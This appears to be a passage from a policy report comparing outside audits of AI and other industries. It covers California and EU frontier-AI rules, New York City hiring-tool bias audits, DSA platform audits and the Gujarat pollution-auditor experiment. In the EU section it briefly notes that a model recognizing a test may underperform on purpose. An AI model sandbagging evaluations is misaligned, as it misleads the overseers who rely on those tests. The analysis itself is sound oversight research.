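Newsom was already considering compulsory outside scrutiny when he signed the two laws. Johnson reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators working inside their companies, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

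On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 and a more aggressive companion bill, which would limit how fast developers can advance their models, carry out the recommendations of the Newsom administration's November report and in places go beyond them. The state attorney general's department is co-sponsoring both bills.

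State assignment is a big change from the arrangement at Anthropic, which invited METR and can end its access. A developer under AB 1 couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. Evaluators could still grow too friendly with the staff they sit beside, as critics of Anthropic's arrangement fear, and the state would have to find enough evaluators.

Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would also cover more companies. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so low revenue would no longer exempt a company. According to Mowshowitz, the bill's computing threshold for a frontier model is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

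Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain the incident. An evaluator who found something alarming could therefore prompt quick action, which an IVO under SB 813 has no power to do.

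The Legislature has only just begun to consider the bill. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports new AI rules, though that does not commit him to signing this one. Congress could also block it, because a state order to admit evaluators looks like the kind of "new substantive obligation" that the FRONTIER Act would forbid.

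## New York City: what happened when hiring tools had to be audited

The laws in Illinois and California haven't produced any audits yet, but New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023 under Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law deals with job applications rather than catastrophes, but several groups of researchers and a state watchdog have examined how it has worked in practice.

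### The audit and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The department enforces the law, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

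The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, the share of applicants it advances, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 42 of the women. The men's selection rate is 50% and the women's is 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84.

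American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the number and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

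The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can tell a good candidate from a bad one. A tool that picked names at random from a large pool would have a ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview tool that scored a candidate's English based on answers given in German. That tool could do very well in a bias audit if it was equally wrong about everyone. Auditors don't have to check for bias by age or disability, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, in practice mostly Indigenous applicants.

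### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

To test what a job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices to candidates from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

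About 95% of these employers had no audit that the researchers could find, but the researchers couldn't show that any particular one had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, might not have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit where nobody could find it. It might also have decided that its tool didn't "substantially" assist its recruiters. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes the way its recruiters use it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

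Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That may be a success for the law, though nobody knows whether the company's human reviewers are fairer than the tools.

The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell students, so the rate could be different for warehouse or restaurant jobs. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe a longer search. After hundreds of hours, they had found only 44 reports by November 2024, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report.

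Some employers seem to have paid for audits and then kept them private. Several auditors told researchers that they had clients who did this, and some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld bad results, although their data can't prove it. Employers would have had a good reason to withhold them, because failing to publish an audit for a year costs at most $547,500 in fines for a single violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

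The tools did worse in the larger collection, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. However, each audit contains many ratios, and some of the low ones may reflect small groups.

### What the auditors had to work with

The city's rules specify the calculation, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors must decide for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about how the audits went.

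Auditors often had trouble getting data. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and the law places no duty on vendors. Some vendors resisted sharing data they considered proprietary or sensitive. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get enough data for a proper audit.

The same auditor said that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said it still happened, often based on names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male. Some employers had another in-house department do the audit and counted that as independent.

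The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some did the calculations and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that someone else's audit was sound. A few refused to call themselves auditors because they thought auditors shouldn't give advice, and giving advice was more profitable.

In 83% of the published audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 150, or 28%, and their impact ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues made the same worst-case calculation wherever an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that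 the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

Employers may also pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% of reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor made up the scores with a random-number generator, so the audit didn't test the hiring tool.

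The audits did some good inside companies. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the process got clients to write down how their AI systems worked and to talk about bias, though some had at first denied that bias was possible.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's verdict that enforcement was "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

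*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the problems concerned the audits' quality, independence, data and methods, and whether employers had posted them properly. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The 17 problems were therefore among companies that had at least tried to comply, and they don't show how many employers that had published no audit were breaking the law.

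The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 line, only three reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer instead. Better phone operators would help only a little, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software made the decision or whether the law covered it.

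The department didn't use its own enforcement workbook for the 32 reviews or consult the city's technology office. Although Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did.

In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and track the yearly audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations proactively, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. DLA Piper advised employers to expect stricter enforcement. That seems right for employers that publish audits, but those that publish nothing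 face little added risk.

### Would large AI developers behave differently?

Employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, the city barely enforced it, and the audit measured too little. These failures made each other worse, but they wouldn't all occur under a law like Illinois's, which covers a few large AI developers.

Companies exempting themselves from the law probably did the most damage in New York, and this is the problem least likely to recur in Illinois. Illinois determines which companies are covered by their computing operations and revenue, which leave much less room for interpretation than New York's phrase "substantially assist". Only a handful of companies are near the Illinois thresholds, so officials and journalists can list most of them and will notice if one publishes no audit. The duty to get an audit also falls on the company that built the model, so the auditor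 doesn't have to get data from a vendor with no obligation to help. Companies would still have some discretion, because developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used and could argue that a departure from their framework wasn't material.

Weak enforcement could easily recur in Illinois. A short list of companies makes a missing report obvious, but New York City had all 32 reports and still overlooked most of what the Comptroller found. Those reports were mostly tables of ratios that a careful reader could check with a calculator. An Illinois official would have to judge whether an auditor had properly examined a company's tests for biological weapons, perhaps from a heavily redacted copy. Complaints would be even less useful, because the public can't see that a developer skipped an internal safety test. An employee could, so protecting whistleblowers is more important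 than running a hotline.

Illinois's audit would also be narrow, but in a different way. New York auditors calculate a number that the city defines and that leaves out most of what matters about a hiring tool, whereas an Illinois auditor will check promises that the developer chose. The Illinois audit is still broader, since it covers internal controls and the authority of senior staff, and a broken promise can lead to a fine. But because New York's audits use the same measure, Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 of them and spot errors, such as impact ratios above 1, which are impossible under the city's definition. That kind of comparison won't be possible in Illinois, because each developer's framework will contain different promises.

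AI developers would also have an incentive to hide bad results because, like employers, they may fear that an honest audit will help someone sue them. They would find it harder than employers do to keep the whole report private, so they would have more reason to seek a lenient auditor or redact the worst findings.

### The City Council's 2026 proposals

The New York City Council has not yet fixed Local Law 144. The Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but doesn't itself change the audits.

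A much more ambitious package followed on 25 September 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that it would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation and have a kill switch. Whistleblowers could earn money by reporting violations, and residents could sue an AI company if they were harmed by a tool whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Council Speaker Julie Menin, who once ran the department that now enforces Local Law 144, argued that the city regulates barber shops and nail salons but hardly regulates AI.

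All 51 council members were invited to a hearing on the bills on 5 October. It lasted about ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and former employees of three AI companies among the scheduled witnesses. The bills were still proposals at that point.

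The validation bill, Introduction 2602, would apply before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz objected in written testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), that the bill doesn't adequately separate risky systems from harmless ones and could delay widely used, low-risk software. The Chamber would limit the duty to clearly defined high-risk uses and replace compulsory approval with risk assessments and documentation. It also complained that several bills in the package would hold companies to standards that haven't been written yet. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) calls the idea a city-run permit system that would hit start-ups hardest.

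Compulsory validation would deal with the worst problem in Local Law 144, because sellers would have to validate their tools no matter how much weight customers give them. Whistleblower payments and private lawsuits could also bring in evidence that the 311 line never did. But a frontier law is easier to enforce because it covers only a few companies, and a rule for nearly all AI software would lose that advantage. The city would have to check validations for a huge range of products, when it found only one problem in 32 bias audits and the state found 17.

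## European Union: outside assessment with exceptions

The European Union has three separate sets of rules on outside checks, and two of them let many companies do without an outsider.

| Rules | Who is covered | Outside check | When a company can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it and whose models pose "systemic risk" | Independent evaluation of the model | The model is about as safe as an earlier one, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
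| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring, credit and medical care | Assessment by an approved body | Most uses outside biometrics and regulated products |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly audit | Never |

### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must test these models and reduce the risks, but they may do the testing themselves.

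The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called outside assessment perhaps the most contentious measure in the drafting. They argued that a law requiring outside checks on syringes and boilers shouldn't exempt powerful AI models. They added that a European start-up building on a large developer's model usually has to accept the developer's terms or go without the model, so it can't demand safety evidence itself.

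The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These are evaluations rather than audits, and the evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or operationally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security rules, and the developer must give them adequate access, which could include the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code still doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

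A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks related to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

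Suppose a developer releases a small model that scores no higher on biology than its model from early 2025. The developer can skip the outside evaluation for biological weapons, but still needs one for cyberattacks if the new model is much better at hacking.

This exception saves scarce evaluators from testing every minor variant, which matters when a company releases several models in two months. But it doesn't require that an outsider ever tested the reference model. Any model released before the Code's publication can qualify as the reference model if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer also runs the benchmarks, and a model that recognizes a test may do badly on purpose. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty but doesn't specify its size. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the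 research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, close to the four-week search that Soder and Oueslati had proposed. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. It can then release the model. That model can later serve as the reference for another one, so a developer could combine the exceptions and release a series of models that no outsider has evaluated.

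Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluation requirement. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information, inspect models, order recalls and fine developers. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected gradual enforcement because companies can't change their practices immediately. The Commission has not announced a fine for skipping an outside evaluation. A developer that skips one has a good chance of qualifying for an exception, so the first dispute is likely to be about whether it searched hard enough for an evaluator or chose a fair reference model.

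### High-risk systems and self-assessment

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment of "high-risk" systems, covering matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure, the company does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

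A hiring tool that needs an independent bias audit in New York City will therefore not need an outside assessor in the EU. The EU's requirements cover much more than an impact ratio, but the company itself will judge whether it has met them.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition. A seller that fully applies official European standards can assess its own system. If it doesn't fully apply them, or if no such standards exist, it needs an assessment from a "notified body", an organization that a national authority has approved to assess products. For systems meant for the police or immigration services, a public authority acts as the notified body.

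AI in products already covered by their own safety laws follows the assessment procedure in those laws. Medical-device law, for example, usually requires a notified body to assess software that helps diagnose a serious illness, but it may let the maker of a low-risk device do its own assessment.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

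### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Compulsory audits have already taken place under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online platforms. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check each of the platform's duties, several of which concern the recommendation algorithms that choose what users see. A platform must explain the main factors its algorithm uses, offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and assess and reduce the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as harm to children or elections.

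The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 services with negative reports. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no report by December 2025.

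These totals overstate how strict the auditors were, because a few failures can produce a negative overall opinion. On individual duties, 79% of second-round opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, down from 11% negative the year before. These percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG also sells DSA audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement.

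Auditors were most useful on procedures they could check against records. In the second round, 43% of reports were negative on whether platforms promptly told people the outcome of their complaints about illegal content and how to challenge it, up from 15% in the first round. The share of reports finding that a platform had failed to explain to users why it restricted their content fell from 26% to 5%.

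### When auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors declined to judge whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had properly assessed and reduced systemic risks. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY skipped for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on risk assessment in 18% of reports, on risk reduction in 17%, and on the general duty to protect children in 14%. They gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

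Auditors usually withheld a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating the platform. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had advised them to do so often in these cases, since the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Some withheld a conclusion because evidence was missing, which was the reason the fashion retailer Zalando's auditors gave.

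Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping a duty under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors' worry that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen is reasonable, but they could have stated that limit and reported what they found. Readers would then have had an audit opinion on the duties that regulators suspected the platforms of breaking.

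The Commission has since reached some conclusions of its own. In November 2026 it told TikTok to change its recommendation feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In December it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely the same through four of Meta's yearly assessments. The finding came more than two and a half years after the investigation began, and Meta can still contest it. A critical audit in 2024 could have given users and investors a much earlier warning.

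The consulting firm FTI, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), gave negative opinions on X's systemic-risk duties even though the Commission was investigating the company. FTI found, for example, that X had described a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO followed the industry group's advice and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

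Albert notes that the DSA allows companies to change auditors and that other EU audit rules require periodic changes. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors. But the change replaced a critical opinion with no opinion, and nothing in the DSA prevented this.

### How auditors examined the algorithms

EY, KPMG and Deloitte all limited what they would say about algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY refused to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not work as intended. Holznagel argues that this risk is a reason to examine the algorithms.

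Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors of four platforms checked the same duties in the first round of audits. EY checked whether users could control their recommendations on Facebook and Instagram by confirming that a setting existed and was easy to reach. On YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the setting, but didn't report how much they changed. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence about every change TikTok had made to its algorithm during the year.

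TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted it couldn't check something, while YouTube, Facebook and Instagram passed with evidence that was no stronger. If that pattern continues, a platform is better off with an auditor that is less candid about what it couldn't check.

An auditor can confirm that a setting exists but miss how it works. Holznagel reports that Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users would have to keep selecting it because the choice didn't last. EY didn't mention this as a problem. Platforms' own explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

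The study suggests that auditors test algorithms by simulating users. An auditor could create accounts for imaginary teenagers and adults with the same interests, then compare the advertisements they receive. This would test the algorithm's behaviour instead of the platform's description of it, although details such as how long each account stays logged in can change the result. The study covered only four public reports, and the auditors may have described more thorough tests in confidential annexes.

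In the first round, between 13% and 25% of auditors' opinions on the rules about explaining recommendations and offering an alternative were negative. In the second, none were. Platforms probably improved their explanations and settings. But a platform can explain its feed clearly and still recommend harmful videos, so the result is weak evidence about whether the feeds are safe.

### Who defined the standard

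Much of the DSA is vague, and auditors often let the platform decide what it means. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations. When the law required Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, EY used Facebook's definition, which was 72 hours. Facebook also defined "frequently" posting illegal content as doing so seven times in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. Publishing these definitions was useful because outsiders could then criticize them. But the DSA requires an opinion on compliance with the law, and an auditor who accepts the company's definition of a legal duty is checking the company's promises instead, much as an Illinois auditor will.

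Auditors had particular trouble with systemic risk, for which there were no settled benchmarks. Most checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks, but didn't say whether it had found the right ones. Albert found that they mainly recommended clearer policies and better paperwork.

Official guidance seems to help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines. Some reports from this third round were still unpublished on 1 December. In one that was published, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running and rejected its reasons for not checking every user's age. Pornhub's refusal after the first negative opinion shows how little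 an auditor can achieve unless a regulator acts on the findings.

The audits will soon cover OpenAI, a frontier developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function now falls under the audit requirement. OpenAI must comply with the new duties by the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). Auditors have already struggled with video feeds, and they will now have to examine a service that writes a new answer to each question.

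### The scientific panel

The EU also has a scientific panel whose members AI companies neither choose nor pay. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel, which advises its AI Office, the body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They serve renewable two-year terms and must declare their interests publicly. Members can't be employed by a model provider or under contract to one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

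The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). A simple majority of members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the reasons and the relevant facts. The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. Without an alert, a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

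Under this arrangement, experts needn't worry that criticism will lose them a client, because a developer can't respond to an alert by replacing the panel, the way X replaced FTI. But the panel doesn't inspect every developer each year, and its members need some reason for suspicion before they can raise an alert. If a danger is visible only in a company's private records, they may never learn enough to ask for them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that the rules don't settle who would pay for the computing power an investigation needs.

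The panel also draws on the same small pool of experts as private auditors do. Its members include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The Commission's description of the panel, updated in November, does not mention any alert.

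### If there is no one to hire

The Code's exception for a shortage of evaluators, which the Frontier Model Forum has also noted, is reasonable. Without it, a shortage could delay a harmless model for months, or developers might hire anyone willing to sign a report. The DSA has no such exception, and its audit requirement quickly created a market in which nearly every platform found an auditor. But the necessary skills developed much more slowly. The firms that did most of the work had no settled method for judging an algorithm's risks and often avoided judging them.

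The Code's exception avoids that problem by letting the developer rely on its own judgement. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it puts the chance of serious misuse below 2%, and it estimates 1% from its own tests. Because it found no evaluator, it must allow for the possibility that its tests missed something. The developer decides how much to add, so it could raise its estimate to 1.5% and still release the model. It also has some control over whether evaluators are available, because it decides when to start looking and what terms to offer.

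Public testers would be a better fallback. The AI Act already lets the AI Office evaluate models and appoint outside experts, including panel members, to help. The Commission could ask any developer that can't find an evaluator to give the AI Office access before release. The Office would need enough staff and computing power to test models quickly. This fallback would also give developers who prefer a private evaluator a reason to search harder for one.

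## Who chooses and pays the auditor

X could replace a critical auditor because the Digital Services Act lets the platform choose its auditor. Illinois and California also let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, although both restrict some conflicts of interest. A company can use that freedom to find a lenient auditor, but it is hard to measure how often this happens because outsiders rarely know what an honest auditor would have reported. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) were able to check auditors' reports on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending someone else to measure the pollution again.

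### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

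The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to be audited in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 plants in a treatment group for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each treatment plant, which had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

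Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the control plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit for chimney dust, but repeat checks found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

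Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a plant in the treatment group, so better auditors in that group can't explain the difference.

The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the gap, and limiting their influence shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

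The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. AI developers might respond to honest audits in the same way, fixing only the problems that regulators punish. A developer facing a $1 million fine in Illinois has much less to fear than a factory about to lose its electricity.

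### Which part of the treatment worked

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. A legislator who copied only the random assignment could not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

There is some evidence about which parts helped. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to control plants, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it to the whole treatment group at once, so another change at that time might explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped. Audit firms that had recently undergone one reported more accurately at their control plants, though not at their treatment plants, perhaps because they realized that control plants might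 be checked too.

Higher pay probably did little by itself. The firms working in both groups had the extra money and still misreported at control plants. The average fee increase was also smaller than the estimated cost of the work auditors had been skipping.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite occasional checks. If nobody checked, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began colluding with the auditors.

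Gujarat's regulator later began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since 29 August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

In American financial auditing, the audited company still pays the auditor, but an inspector now checks the auditor's work. This change followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts from investors and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, so a harsh audit could have cost it more than the audit fee. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury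 convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its audit business.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limits the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, supervises the PCAOB. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it did not. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, now through a committee of independent directors.

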